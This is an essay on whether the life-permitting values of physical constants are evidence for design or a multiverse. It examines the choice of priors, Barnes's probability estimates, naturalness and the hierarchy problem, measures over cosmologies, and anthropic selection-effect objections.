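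Physicists use log-uniform priors when they don't know the scale of a quantity. *Searching for coupled, hyperlight scalars across cosmic history* (2025) mentions one as a way to avoid arbitrarily preferring a particular energy scale. It also uses a log-uniform prior for the starting value of a hypothetical field, which required choosing cutoffs, in this case 0.01 and 1.

A better argument against a log-uniform prior for the cosmological constant is that it puts most of its probability very close to zero, which makes sense only if zero is special. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) follows the physicist Steven Weinberg in holding that zero isn't special for this constant, so the prior should be flat near zero. The same paper says that for most other cosmological parameters, the prior depends sensitively on which theory we assume.

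We can also rule out variables invented to get a particular result. The philosopher Robin Collins pointed out that a suitable change of variable can make any successful prediction look trivial. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, predicts the electron's magnetism to about one part in a billion. We could define a new variable for which nearly all possible values correspond to magnetisms within that tiny interval, and a uniform prior over it would make the agreement with experiment unremarkable. If we allowed this, no precise prediction could count in favour of a theory. Barnes concludes that the theory has to help us decide which variable is simplest. That excludes Collins's invented variable but leaves v, v² and log v, which are all simple.

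Some critics think any choice of prior is a mistake. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) shares Hossenfelder's objection to claims of improbability, and holds that adding a prior brings back the arbitrariness that naturalness was supposed to remove. Fowlie replies that the prior describes our uncertainty and isn't part of the theory. This is a good reason to allow priors, but not to prefer a particular one, since two equally ignorant people can describe their ignorance with different priors.

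### Using a set of priors

We can use a set of priors instead of one and accept only the conclusions that every prior in the set supports. Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability. It gives a range, from the lowest probability that any prior in the set yields to the highest. Physicists sometimes do something similar on a small scale. *Beyond thermal approximations* (2026), which concerns hypothetical particles similar to axions, runs the same analysis with a log-uniform prior over the energy scale that governs the particles' interactions, and then with a uniform prior over the amount of extra radiation they would add to the early universe.

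Suppose our set of priors for the Higgs value v contains those uniform in v² and in v, the power-law priors between these and log-uniform, and log-uniform priors with lower cutoffs on v² between 10⁻³⁵ and 10⁻¹²⁰. All have the Planck scale as their upper limit. The probability of the life-permitting range is then between about 10⁻³³ and 3.5 percent. A life-permitting Higgs value is improbable on chance under every prior in the set, but how improbable depends on the prior.

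This disagreement can change which hypothesis is more probable. Suppose a rival to chance makes a life-permitting Higgs value certain and has a prior probability of one in a thousand. With the prior uniform in v, the evidence makes the rival more probable than chance by about 4 × 10¹³ to 1. With the log-uniform prior that gives a life-permitting value a 3.5 percent probability under chance, the likelihood ratio is only about 29, and chance is still favoured by about 35 to 1.

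The set of priors also needs a boundary. If it contains every possible prior, the probability of a life-permitting universe can be anything from 0 to 1, and observing one is not evidence for or against any hypothesis. A defender of fine-tuning arguments therefore has to exclude priors that are concentrated in the life-permitting range. Between 10⁻⁶⁰ and 1, for example, a prior would have to give that range about 25 times the probability that a log-uniform prior does to make life as probable as not. Choosing such a prior without a reason seems suspicious, especially for someone who knows the measured value. But a theory that predicted a small Higgs value could supply a reason, so excluding these priors is a judgement about physics.

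The argument is less sensitive to the choice of prior when it uses several constants. Barnes multiplies the probabilities for the cosmological constant, the Higgs value and the numbers that set the masses of the up quark, the down quark and the electron. He uses uniform priors as upper estimates for the last three, and gets a total of less than 10⁻¹³⁶. We can repeat his calculation with log-uniform priors, using a lower cutoff of 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for the cosmological constant and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the others:

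| Constant | Barnes's estimate | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 50 percent |
| Higgs value (v²) | 10⁻³³ | 2.0 percent |
| Up quark | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 92 percent |
| Down quark | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 percent |
| Electron | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 percent |
| All five | 10⁻¹³⁶ | 1 in 90,000 |

The two totals differ by more than 130 powers of ten, but even the larger one is small enough to favour a rival that has a prior probability of one in a thousand and makes life certain. Both totals assume that the constants are independent. If one mechanism set the masses of the down quark and the electron together, we might have to leave out the electron's factor, and the log-uniform total would rise to about one in 6,000.

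## Do the priors physicists use settle the matter?

Barnes regards the uniform priors behind his total of 10⁻¹³⁶ as the ones physicists already use. Physicists need priors to test any theory with free parameters, and he proposes using the same ones to calculate how probable a life-permitting universe is. If he is right, physicists have already chosen a prior for reasons that have nothing to do with God or other universes.

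### How a theory with free parameters makes predictions

Suppose that theory T has one free parameter, α. Each value of α gives its own probability for the data D, and the likelihood of the theory as a whole is the average of these, weighted by the prior:

P(D | T) = ∫ P(D | α, T) p(α | T) dα

Fowlie illustrates this with a falling object. In the usual law, its height depends on the time and the square of the time. A rival law adds an unknown number c times the cube of the time. If the prior for c is a bell curve with a width of 50 m/s³, four measurements favour the usual law by about 120 to 1, because the rival law spreads its probability over many paths the object didn't take. If the prior keeps c well below 1 m/s³, the two laws predict almost the same thing, so the measurements favour neither.

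The right width for the prior on c depends on what the extra term represents. The coefficient c should be tiny if the term represents a slow change in the strength of gravity, but it could be large if the object is a fluttering sheet of paper. Here the prior comes from what we know about gravity and paper.

Barnes applies the same formula to the universe, with the existence of life as the data. His argument has five steps:

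1. Evidence strongly favours one hypothesis over another if it is far more probable on the first.
2. We can't survey every possible set of laws, so we should keep the known laws and vary only their constants.
3. Naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world, gives no reason to expect some values of the constants rather than others.
4. Physicists already have priors that represent this lack of reasons, so we can use them to calculate the likelihood of a life-permitting universe on naturalism.
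5. That likelihood is vanishingly small.

Naturalism is the chance hypothesis here. Barnes concludes that a life-permitting universe favours the existence of God, a conclusion that also requires an estimate of how probable such a universe would be if God existed.

The fourth step assumes that the prior a physicist would use for a constant is also the right prior if naturalism is true. Barnes reasons that physicists leave deeper principles out of their priors, so assuming there are none changes nothing. But physicists often expect an undiscovered theory to explain a constant, and this affects which values they find plausible. The success of ordinary measurement doesn't support these priors either, because precise data usually outweigh the prior.

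### The calculation, constant by constant

For a mass or an energy density, the limit is the Planck scale. A heavier particle could form a larger black hole, and quantum theory spreads it over a smaller region. At the Planck mass, these two sizes are about equal, so the particle would be a black hole. Barnes claims only that present theories can't describe such particles, not that they would really form.

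For a pure number, such as the one that multiplies the Higgs value to give the electron's mass, physicists often expect a value of order one, or not very far from 1. John Barrow and Frank Tipler justified this by arguing that the pure numbers in formulas are usually products of a few small factors. For example, we can tell from the units of length and gravity that a pendulum's period must be some number times √(length/gravity), and the number is 2π, or about 6.3. Barnes represents physicists' expectation with a prior that peaks at 1 and puts half of its probability below 1. A uniform prior between 0 and 1 then gives an upper estimate of the probability of very small values.

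| Constant | Condition for life | Factor in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | Within 10⁻⁹⁰ of the Planck density either side of zero | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Higgs value, squared | 6 × 10⁻³⁵ to 10⁻³³ in Planck units | 10⁻³³ |
| Up quark, down quark and electron | Numbers below 3 × 10⁻⁵, 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹³ together |
| Neutrinos | Numbers adding up to less than 5 × 10⁻¹² | Left out; would be 10⁻³³ |
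| Strong force and electromagnetism | Moderate ranges | Left out; not very small |
| Ordinary and dark matter per photon | Uncertain | Left out; origin unknown |
| Early density variations | Roughly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Left out; 10⁻⁴ or more |
| Curvature of space | Close to flat | Left out; prior disputed |

The first three rows give 10⁻¹³⁶. Most of the omissions make the total larger than it might be. Including neutrinos would reduce it to 10⁻¹⁶⁹, but Barnes leaves them out because massless neutrinos would also permit life and physicists don't know how neutrinos get their masses.

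The order-one expectation fits poorly for particles that have little to do with life. Besides the neutrinos and the three particles in the table, the standard model has six quarks and leptons (the family that includes the electron). The number for the top quark is about 0.99, but those for the bottom, charm and strange quarks, the muon and the tau lie between about 0.0005 and 0.025. If each number were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that at least five of the six would be below 0.03 is about one in 7 million. So small values seem to be normal for these numbers, and the factor of 10⁻¹³ is probably much too small. Correcting it would make little difference to the total, because the cosmological constant and the Higgs value account for 123 of its 136 powers of ten.

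### The Little Question

The second step restricts the calculation to universes with our laws. Barnes would prefer to answer what he calls the Big Question: of all the ways a physical universe could have been, is ours what we would expect if naturalism is true? But nobody can list all possible laws, put a prior over them and work out which would permit life. He therefore asks the Little Question, which varies only the constants of our present theories. Physicists know how to solve the equations of those theories with other constants, and the list of constants is definite.

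The worry is that we consider only universes with our laws because they are easier to study. If laws that permit life easily were common elsewhere, the Little Question would give a misleading answer. Barnes replies that the restriction should favour naturalism, because it limits us to universes that share the laws of one we know to be habitable. He adds that physicists have tried other laws and haven't found any that permit life without fine-tuning. For example, matter would not clump with repulsive gravity, and there would be no stable atoms with classical electromagnetism and no quantum mechanics.

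The comparison with bears is weaker than it looks. The universes in the calculation share our equations, but a uniform prior puts nearly all of its probability on constants near the Planck scale, so most of them are nothing like ours. The other laws on Barnes's list are mostly simple, because those are the ones whose consequences physicists can work out. Someone who had the equations of the standard model but had never seen the world might not realise that they allow living things.

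In 2006, Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez argued that a universe without the weak nuclear force could still have stars and chemistry if other parameters changed to suit. This habitable region is far from ours, but it requires particle-mass numbers even smaller than the actual ones, so it would add almost nothing to a calculation with Barnes's priors.

A deeper theory might also replace the present laws and make the constants less surprising. Barnes answers that it might equally make them more surprising, and that these possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel, because a likelihood is an average over the possibilities. Suppose there is one chance in a million that deeper laws give life-permitting constants a probability of 1/10. Then the likelihood on naturalism is at least 10⁻⁷, not 10⁻¹³⁶, even if every other possibility contributes nothing.

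He could say that one in a million is too generous, since laws that favour life-permitting constants may be extremely rare among possible laws. That may be right, but the Little Question was supposed to make judgements about all possible laws unnecessary. This judgement would also be harsh on theories that physicists have proposed for reasons unrelated to life, the best known of which would explain why the Higgs value is so small.

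### Naturalness

In quantum field theory, the theory behind the standard model, a parameter's measured value is often the sum of a bare value and a quantum correction. The bare value is the number in the theory's equations, and the correction comes from a particle's interactions with the fluctuations of every field it responds to. If both are enormous and nearly cancel, physicists call the parameter unnatural or fine-tuned, whether or not its value matters for life.

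Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, gives the formula for the parameter m² that determines the Higgs value. Its largest correction comes from the top quark:

m² = m₀² − (3y² / 8π²) Λ² + smaller terms

Here m₀² is the bare value, y is the top quark's number (about 1), and Λ is the energy up to which the theory holds. The measured m² is about 100 GeV squared in size, or 10⁴ GeV². The size of the correction depends on Λ:

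| Theory holds up to | Correction from the top quark, compared with measured m² |
|---|---|
| 1,000 GeV | 4 times larger |
| 10,000 GeV | 400 times larger |
| Planck mass, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV | 5 × 10³² times larger |

If the standard model holds up to the Planck scale, the bare value has to cancel the correction to more than 30 digits. This is the hierarchy problem. Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, compares this cancellation to finding two galaxies of similar size whose star counts differ by a number many orders of magnitude smaller than either count. For the cosmological constant, the correction grows with the fourth power of the energy. De Vuyst (2020), in *A Natural Introduction to Fine-Tuning*, puts the difference between the calculated and observed values at 121 orders of magnitude.

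In 1980 Gerard 't Hooft proposed the rule that a small parameter is acceptable only if setting it to zero makes the theory more symmetrical. The electron's mass meets this condition because, if it were zero, left-handed and right-handed electrons would be independent of each other. This extra symmetry keeps the quantum corrections proportional to the mass itself, so a small mass stays small without any cancellation. Setting the Higgs parameter to zero adds no comparable protection in a theory with heavy particles. Barnes quotes 't Hooft's rule in support of the order-one expectation, but the rule allows the quarks and the electron to have small masses, so it doesn't justify the factor of 10⁻¹³.

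It gives more support to his prior for the Higgs value. If m² is the difference between two unrelated numbers of Planck size, a tiny m² is extremely improbable even under a log-uniform prior over one of them. The same is true of any smooth prior, because the probability depends mainly on the prior's density where the numbers cancel. This largely removes the disagreement between priors that give the Higgs range a probability of 10⁻³³ and priors that give it 2 percent, and the tiny figure is roughly right. Fowlie shows that avoiding this result would require a prior with an extremely narrow peak where the two numbers cancel.

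However, the cancellation may not be real. Λ is the high energy at which one method of calculation cuts off the theory's equations. Another standard method, dimensional regularization, has no such cutoff and shows no obvious cancellation. Wells therefore separates two problems. The intrinsic problem is the cancellation against Λ within the standard model, which he suspects may not be a real problem. The extrinsic problem arises if nature contains heavy particles that interact with the Higgs field, because contributions from their masses would then have to cancel. If there are no such particles, and gravity doesn't play a similar role, the standard model has no extrinsic problem.

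Peskin replies that changing the method only hides the difficulty. Under either method, any particle of mass M that interacts with the Higgs field contributes a term proportional to M², and he expects such particles to exist because the standard model is incomplete. But no one knows their masses, or what a quantum theory of gravity would contribute. So Barnes's factor of 10⁻³³ depends on a physical assumption about energies where he says our theories can't be trusted.

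### Sensitivity and probability

Physicists measure the amount of tuning by asking how strongly a result responds to a small change in a parameter p. A common measure, due to Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice, is:

Δ = |d ln M² / d ln p|

If Δ is 100, changing p by 1 percent would roughly double M² or cancel it. In Fowlie's simplified model of the Z boson, Δ is about 2 × 10³². Apart from the 2, this is also the factor by which the measured mass favours a rival model without Planck-scale corrections, if both models have the same log-uniform prior.

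*The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry -- really?* (2025) discusses a different test, practical naturalness, which requires only that each independent contribution to a quantity be no larger than about the quantity itself. Supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner, looks much less finely tuned on this test, so whether a theory counts as natural can depend on the measure used.

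High sensitivity isn't the same as low probability. The slightest breath of air can change which way a pencil balanced on its point falls, but this doesn't make any direction improbable. Williams (2018), in *Two Notions of Naturalness*, argues that physicists use "naturalness" for two distinct ideas. One is the autonomy of scales, which means that what happens at low energies shouldn't depend on the fine details of what happens at very high energies. Engineers can calculate how water flows without knowing about quarks, and physicists hope that the same independence holds throughout nature. The other is statistical typicality, which means that a parameter's value should be probable according to some measure over possible theories.

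Supersymmetry shows that whether a theory restores the autonomy of scales is a separate question from whether theories like it are common among all possible theories. If the partner particles had low enough masses, they would make the Higgs value insensitive to high-energy physics, which would restore the autonomy of scales. Physicists still disagree about whether such theories are common.

Neither idea gives the fine-tuning argument the probability it needs. Autonomy of scales concerns one theory at a time, and we need no prior to calculate whether it fails. Typicality concerns probabilities, but it requires a complete list of possible theories and a measure over them, and physicists have neither. They don't agree on which low-energy theories are possible, because some that look consistent may be impossible to combine with quantum gravity.

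If a prior only describes our uncertainty, as Fowlie holds, we can assign one without a list of theories or a process that chooses among them. This is a good answer to Wells, who says that naturalness makes sense only if the parameters come from something like a throw of dice. But the resulting probability depends on our judgement that the bare value and the correction are unrelated. Fowlie's calculation also compares two physical theories and doesn't consider a designer. The theory that gains by a factor of 10³² is the one without Planck-scale corrections to the Z boson's mass.

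### What naturalness led physicists to expect

Naturalness has had successes. In the 1930s, the electron's electromagnetic energy seemed to require a large cancellation until Victor Weisskopf showed that the positron, the electron's antiparticle, removes the need for one. In 1974, Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee applied similar reasoning to the kaon, another particle, to estimate the mass of the charm quark shortly before experiments found it. De Vuyst counts only the charm quark as a real prediction from naturalness, since physicists had already discovered the positron when Weisskopf did his work.

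The Higgs parameter led to a much larger prediction. If the cancellation does not occur, the figures for the top quark suggest that something new should limit the correction at around 1,000 GeV. The main candidates were supersymmetry and theories in which the Higgs boson is made of smaller parts. Both introduce partners of the top quark, whose contributions cancel its own. Peskin writes that supersymmetry requires fine-tuning if these partners are heavier than 1,000 GeV, while the other theories have a weaker limit of 1,000 to 3,000 GeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could search for such particles.

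The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 but hasn't found any of the partners. According to *i-incidental N-naturalness* (2025), the limits on supersymmetry and on a composite Higgs boson have become steadily stricter as data have accumulated. The lack of new physics disappointed some researchers (Lee 2026, *The Large Hadron Collider Is Getting a Major Upgrade*). The machine has now closed for an upgrade, and its more intense successor is due to switch on in 2030 (Conover 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*).

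Naturalness had already failed for the cosmological constant. Its measured value corresponds to an energy of about 0.002 electronvolts, roughly a thousandth of the energy of a photon of visible light. Naturalness implies that new physics should appear at about that energy, but experiments there haven't found any.

Defenders of naturalness draw different conclusions from this record. Peskin still finds his preferred models compelling and hopes the upgraded collider will find partners of the top quark. For him, the main question was always what physical mechanism gives the Higgs field its value, not the size of the cancellation, and the standard model doesn't answer it. *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry -- really?* points out that some supersymmetric particles, the light partners of the Higgs boson, could easily have escaped detection. *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy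 problem* (2025) compares the situation to the Michelson–Morley experiment, whose failure to detect the aether led to a better understanding of relativity. Perhaps naturalness applies to the Higgs boson in a way no one expected.

Others doubt naturalness itself. De Vuyst thinks it is dangerous to treat it as a scientific principle, and Hossenfelder altogether rejects the probabilities it relies on. *Cosmological consequences of spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2025) describes naturalness as a powerful tool for discovery that may not work at every energy.

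Suppose a physicist in 2010 was 80 percent confident that a natural theory explains the Higgs value, and thought that, if so, the LHC had a 75 percent chance of finding evidence for it by now. If the alternatives predicted that the LHC would find nothing new, the physicist's confidence should now be 50 percent. The figures are only illustrative, but the LHC's failure to find such evidence substantially lowers confidence in a natural theory without refuting it.

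This loss helps both the design and multiverse hypotheses, because a natural theory would have explained the small Higgs value without either. But the likelihood of 10⁻³³ on chance depends on the same reasoning about large, unrelated numbers that led physicists to expect new particles. If that reasoning is unreliable, so is this likelihood.

The strong nuclear force provides a test case that doesn't involve life. The standard model allows this force to treat matter and antimatter differently, by an amount that depends on an angle called θ. Experiments show that θ is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰. Barnes considers a uniform prior reasonable for angles, which gives such a small θ a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. As far as physicists can tell, life could exist with θ a million times larger, so neither a designer who wants life nor a multiverse seen from a habitable region would explain why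 θ is so small. Many physicists suspect that an undiscovered mechanism does, possibly one involving a proposed particle called the axion. If they are right, other values that seem extremely improbable might have similar explanations. If θ has no explanation, then a uniform prior can assign an extremely small probability to a value that doesn't need one.

### The flatness problem

The curvature of space, which Barnes leaves out of his total, is a good test because two reasonable priors give opposite answers. Space is flat, meaning that it obeys the geometry taught in school, if the density of the universe exactly equals a critical value. Ω is the actual density divided by the critical one. Any difference between Ω and 1 grows as the universe expands, so Ω had to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1 one second after the big bang for the density to be near the critical value today.

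If Ω at one second had a uniform prior between 0 and 2, the probability of its being as close to 1 as it was would be about 10⁻¹⁵. Many physicists consider this improbable enough to be a reason to believe in inflation. But the early difference from 1 grows in proportion to time, so the same uniform prior at the Planck time, 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds after the big bang, gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁹. Applied to Ω today, it would make a density near the critical value unremarkable. Choosing a uniform prior doesn't determine which moment to apply it to.

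Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart proposed a measure in 1987 that avoids this choice. In classical mechanics, a system's possible states form a space, and there is a standard way to assign sizes to its regions. As the states in a region change over time, the size of the region they occupy stays the same, so it doesn't matter when we measure it. Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart applied this idea in general relativity to simple universes that are the same everywhere and contain a single field.

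In this model, large universes dominate. Let R be the radius of curvature, which is larger the flatter space is. For a given expansion rate, the difference between Ω and 1 is proportional to 1/R², while the total measure of universes with a radius of up to R grows as R³. This happens because the field's momentum is proportional to the volume of space, so a larger universe has more possible states. If we allow only universes with differences down to some smallest value d_min, the share with a difference greater than d is:

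(d_min / d)^(3/2)

With d_min = 10⁻²⁰, only about one universe in 30 million differs from flatness by more than 10⁻¹⁵, and that share goes to zero as d_min does. Hawking and Don Page concluded in 1988 that almost all of these universes are nearly flat, and Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam argued in 2010 that the flatness problem therefore doesn't exist. A nearly flat universe is typical on this measure but extremely improbable under a uniform prior on density, although both calculations use the same laws of gravity.

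One reason to doubt the measure is that its total is infinite, because R has no upper limit. It therefore isn't yet a probability, and the same difficulty arises with a constant that can take any positive value. Hawking and Page used this measure and found that the probability of inflation was ambiguous, because universes with and without inflation both had infinite measure. In 2008 Gibbons and Neil Turok proposed treating universes as identical if they are too flat for anyone to tell apart, which makes the total finite. They then found that the probability of inflation falls as e^(−3N), where N is the number of times that space grows by a factor of about 2.7. The usual account of inflation requires about 60 such expansions, which gives a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸.

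Joshua Schiffrin and Robert Wald argued in 2012 that there is no clear justification for using the measure to assign probabilities in cosmology. For a gas in a box, the standard measure works because the molecules collide until the gas has lost nearly all trace of how it started. The large-scale distribution of matter would take about the age of the universe to settle down in this way, so we have no reason to think it has. They also point out that real universes aren't the same everywhere, and that the probabilities depend on how we include the irregularities.

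Our universe looks special once irregularities are taken into account. Carroll and Tam found that the smoothness of the early universe is extremely untypical, even though its flatness isn't. Roger Penrose had earlier used a related method to estimate the probability of such a smooth beginning at about 1 in 10 to the power 10¹²³, which is far smaller than Barnes's 10⁻¹³⁶. But if we applied this measure consistently to the past, we would have to conclude that the present universe, with its stars and historical records, probably arose from a more disordered state by a rare fluctuation, and that the records are false. Physicists reject this conclusion by assuming that the universe began in a highly ordered state, even though the measure makes such a state extremely improbable.

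## Does it matter that we could not have observed a lifeless universe?

Nobody could have observed constants that rule out life, because a universe with such constants would have no observers. Some critics think this makes the probability of a life-permitting universe irrelevant, however well justified the prior used to calculate it. They argue that since we exist, we would have found life-permitting values whether chance or a designer had set them, so finding them favours neither hypothesis. Philosophers call this the anthropic objection. It relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we could have observed only some of the possible outcomes.

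### The fishing net

The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the standard example of such a bias in 1939. If a fisherman's net lets all the small fish through its holes, a catch of large fish doesn't show that the lake has no small ones. One hypothesis might be that all the fish in the lake are large, and another that half of them are. If ten fish taken at random were all large, the likelihoods of these hypotheses would be 1 and 1/1,024. But ten fish caught in the net are certain to be large on either hypothesis, so the catch favours neither.

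Sober treats the constants in the same way. Write R for the statement that the constants are right for life. The argument for a designer needs R to be more probable on design than on chance. Sober says that we must first add the selection effect to our background knowledge, and he expresses it as "We exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right". Together, the two halves of this statement imply R, so:

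P(R | design, we exist) = P(R | chance, we exist) = 1

Whether the likelihood on chance was 2 percent or 10⁻¹³⁶ before we added this knowledge, it is now 1.

Physicists have used selection effects successfully. The electric attraction between an electron and a proton is roughly 10⁴⁰ times as strong as the gravitational attraction, and the age of the universe, in the natural units of atomic physics, is also about 10⁴⁰. Paul Dirac suspected in 1938 that the two numbers always match, which would require gravity to weaken as the universe ages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Dicke showed in 1961 that the match could be explained without this change. Observers need stars like the Sun and chemical elements that earlier stars made and scattered when they exploded. Both are available only during the period when the two numbers roughly agree, so observers will see the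 coincidence even if gravity never changes.

Brandon Carter generalised this reasoning in 1974 as the anthropic principle, according to which what we can expect to observe is limited by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers. In *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, Azhar and Linnemann point out that "our presence as observers" has no unique meaning in the theories to which physicists apply the principle, because those theories describe nature only within a limited range of energies. They propose a new version of the principle to suit such theories. Sober's "we exist" is somewhat vague for the same reason, but his argument needs only the weak claim that our existence requires life-permitting constants.

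### The firing squad

John Leslie's best-known reply is a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad. All the marksmen fire, and he finds that he is still alive. If there are twelve marksmen and each misses one shot in a hundred, the probability that all of them miss by accident is 10⁻²⁴. He naturally wonders whether they meant to miss. But he could not have observed that they had hit him, so on Sober's analysis his survival has a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses and gives him no reason to suspect that they did.

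Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. A guard who watched the execution would have seen the prisoner die if the shots had hit, so no selection effect limits what the guard could observe. The guard can therefore infer that the marksmen probably missed on purpose. If Sober's analysis were right, the prisoner and the guard could tell each other everything they know and still have to disagree.

Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2005 that Sober had included too much in the background knowledge. For Weisberg, the selection effect consists only of the conditional statement that if we exist, the constants must be right. That statement is also true of lifeless universes, so taking it for granted doesn't rule any of them out, and the probability of R on chance stays just as small. The prisoner can likewise accept that if he can look around, the shots must have missed, and still treat his survival as evidence.

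This gives the right answer for the prisoner, but it doesn't explain why the fisherman learns nothing. Matthew Kotzen proposed in 2012 that we count the selection effect as part of the evidence, along with everything else we know about how the observation came about. Call this information I. The rules of probability then give, for any hypothesis H:

P(R, I | H) = P(I | H) × P(R | I, H)

If I includes the fact that an observer existed, the last factor is 1 on every hypothesis, as Sober says. But the first factor, the probability that an observer would exist, may differ greatly between hypotheses.

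The same net can illustrate both possibilities. Suppose the fisherman casts it once, around a single fish. If all the fish in the lake are large, the net is certain to hold it, and if only one in ten is large, the probability is 1/10. Catching a large fish therefore favours the first hypothesis by 10 to 1, even though the net could never have held a small one. If he instead keeps casting until he catches a fish, he will end up with a large one on either hypothesis, so the catch favours neither.

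Dicke's case resembles the repeated casting, because the universe passes through many periods and observers appear in the ones that suit them. The firing squad is like a single cast, and so is the universe on the chance hypothesis, since there is only one. A multiverse would supply the repeated casts, so selection effects are important to multiverse explanations, but they don't help the hypothesis of a single universe set by chance.

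Sober replied in 2009 that the prisoner's situation differs from ours in its timing. The prisoner was alive before the shots, and this left open whether he would be alive afterwards, so he can learn something from his survival. We never existed at a time when the constants might still have turned out wrong, because they keep the same values throughout the history of the universe. Sober allows that the evidence might favor design over a version of chance on which the constants could switch between right and wrong values from moment to moment, but nobody defends that version.

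We can test this reply with a case in which the draw comes before the observer exists. A clinic holds one frozen egg and one frozen sperm cell, and its staff may combine them only if a machine draws ball number 1 out of a million. Otherwise they must destroy both. As an adult, you learn that you came from that egg and that the records show ball number 1. You couldn't have read of any other result, because you wouldn't have existed. If you had some reason to think that a staff member wanted a baby to be born, you would still suspect cheating, and so would a friend who read the same records. Sober could insist that only the friend's suspicion is reasonable, but it is hard to see why two people with the same information should differ. His objection seems to fail, although the replies to it succeed only if our existence can count as evidence.

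### Evidence that we already had

We have always known that we exist, and this creates a difficulty for the standard Bayesian method. If we are already certain of some evidence E, its probability is 1, and Bayes' theorem leaves every hypothesis where it was:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. It also arises outside arguments about life. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Albert Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity predicts the correct rate, physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But the formula implies that the facts about Mercury could not support the theory for anyone who already knew them.

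Colin Howson's remedy was to ask what probabilities a person would have if they didn't know the evidence. In Mercury's case, we imagine a physicist who knows all the astronomy of 1915 except how Mercury's orbit turns. Robin Collins, who defends the argument from fine-tuning to design, and Bradley Monton, who criticises it, both use this method for the constants. Since the imaginary reasoner doesn't take our existence for granted, Sober's objection doesn't arise.

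Monton points out that this reasoner would be strange. Anyone who knows they are alive can work out that the constants permit life, so the reasoner must be unaware that they exist, or at least that they are alive. It is hard to say what else they would know. They couldn't use the Bible to judge how probable God is, because accounts of human events imply that life exists. Monton allows them arguments that use pure reason or start from very general facts, such as the cosmological argument from the existence of a universe to a cause. Collins lets them know the laws, the initial conditions and every constant except the few under examination.

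Juhl warned in 2007 of a related mistake, which is to count the existence of life twice. Someone might find a designer plausible partly because living things look designed, and then multiply the resulting prior by the likelihood ratio for a life-permitting universe. Fumagalli answers that defenders can draw their prior from separate evidence, for instance by using one set of constants for the prior and another for the likelihoods. This is possible in principle, but it greatly restricts the reasons a defender may use.

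Barnes thinks we don't need the imaginary reasoner. On his view, probabilities don't depend on what any individual believes, so a likelihood is the same before and after anyone learns the evidence, and the order in which we learn things doesn't change the final probabilities.

Suppose design has a prior probability of one in a million, and a life-permitting universe has a probability of 1/10 on design and 10⁻¹⁰ on chance. The likelihood ratio is a billion to 1, so the final odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of design. If life is equally likely to arise in any life-permitting universe, we can learn first either that the constants permit life or that life exists. Whichever we learn first moves the odds to about 1,000 to 1, and learning the other then changes nothing. Sober in effect learns first that life exists, but he starts his calculation after that step and so leaves out the change in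 the odds.

Barnes is right that the order doesn't matter, but we still have to know whether our own opinions already take the existence of life into account. People usually form their views about God knowing that life exists, so if they give design and chance equal odds, it would be a mistake to multiply those odds by a billion. With these likelihoods, even odds now correspond to odds of a billion to 1 against design before we take life into account. Someone who finds those earlier odds absurdly unfavorable to design has a reason to raise their present confidence in it, but someone who finds them about right does not.

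### The Ikeda–Jefferys theorem

Michael Ikeda and Bill Jefferys used the same starting point to argue that life-permitting constants can't count against naturalism at all. Let N mean that natural laws alone govern the universe, F that its constants permit life to arise naturally, and L that it contains life. If natural laws are all there is, life can exist only where the constants allow it, so P(F | N, L) = 1. Bayes' theorem then gives:

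P(N | F, L) = P(N | L) / P(F | L) ≥ P(N | L)

The inequality holds because P(F | L) can't be greater than 1. Once we know that the universe contains life, learning that its constants permit life can raise the probability of naturalism but can't lower it.

Nygaard (2019), in *Fine-Tuning and Probability*, explains this by sorting the universes that contain life into three types. In the first, only natural laws operate, and the constants permit life. In the second, there is a supernatural influence, and the constants also permit life. In the third, the constants don't permit life naturally, but a supernatural power sustains it. If these types have probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 percent, learning that the constants permit life eliminates the third type and raises the probability of naturalism, the first type, from 10 percent to 10/70, or about 14 percent.

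The result is surprising at first, but the mathematics is correct. Some opponents of evolution argue that life could not have arisen naturally in our universe, which would refute naturalism. Given that life exists, one cannot consistently count the impossibility of natural life as evidence against naturalism and also count its possibility as evidence against naturalism.

Nygaard nevertheless thinks the theorem is of little use against fine-tuning arguments, because learning that the constants permit life is different from learning that naturalism makes such constants extremely improbable. The theorem covers only the first discovery. The second affects the probability of naturalism given life, which is the calculation's starting point. In the example, the theorem raises that probability from 10 to 14 percent, but it doesn't explain why the starting figure was 10.

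Nygaard discusses a story that Barnes invented to make the theorem look absurd. Your grandfather tells you that he can move metal with his mind. An explosion then hurls tons of metal shards at the porch where you are both sitting, and they cover the front of the house except for your silhouette and his. Here N means that the shards flew in ordinary paths, F that they all missed you, and L that you are alive. According to the theorem, once you know that you are alive, learning that the shards missed you can't make ordinary paths less probable.

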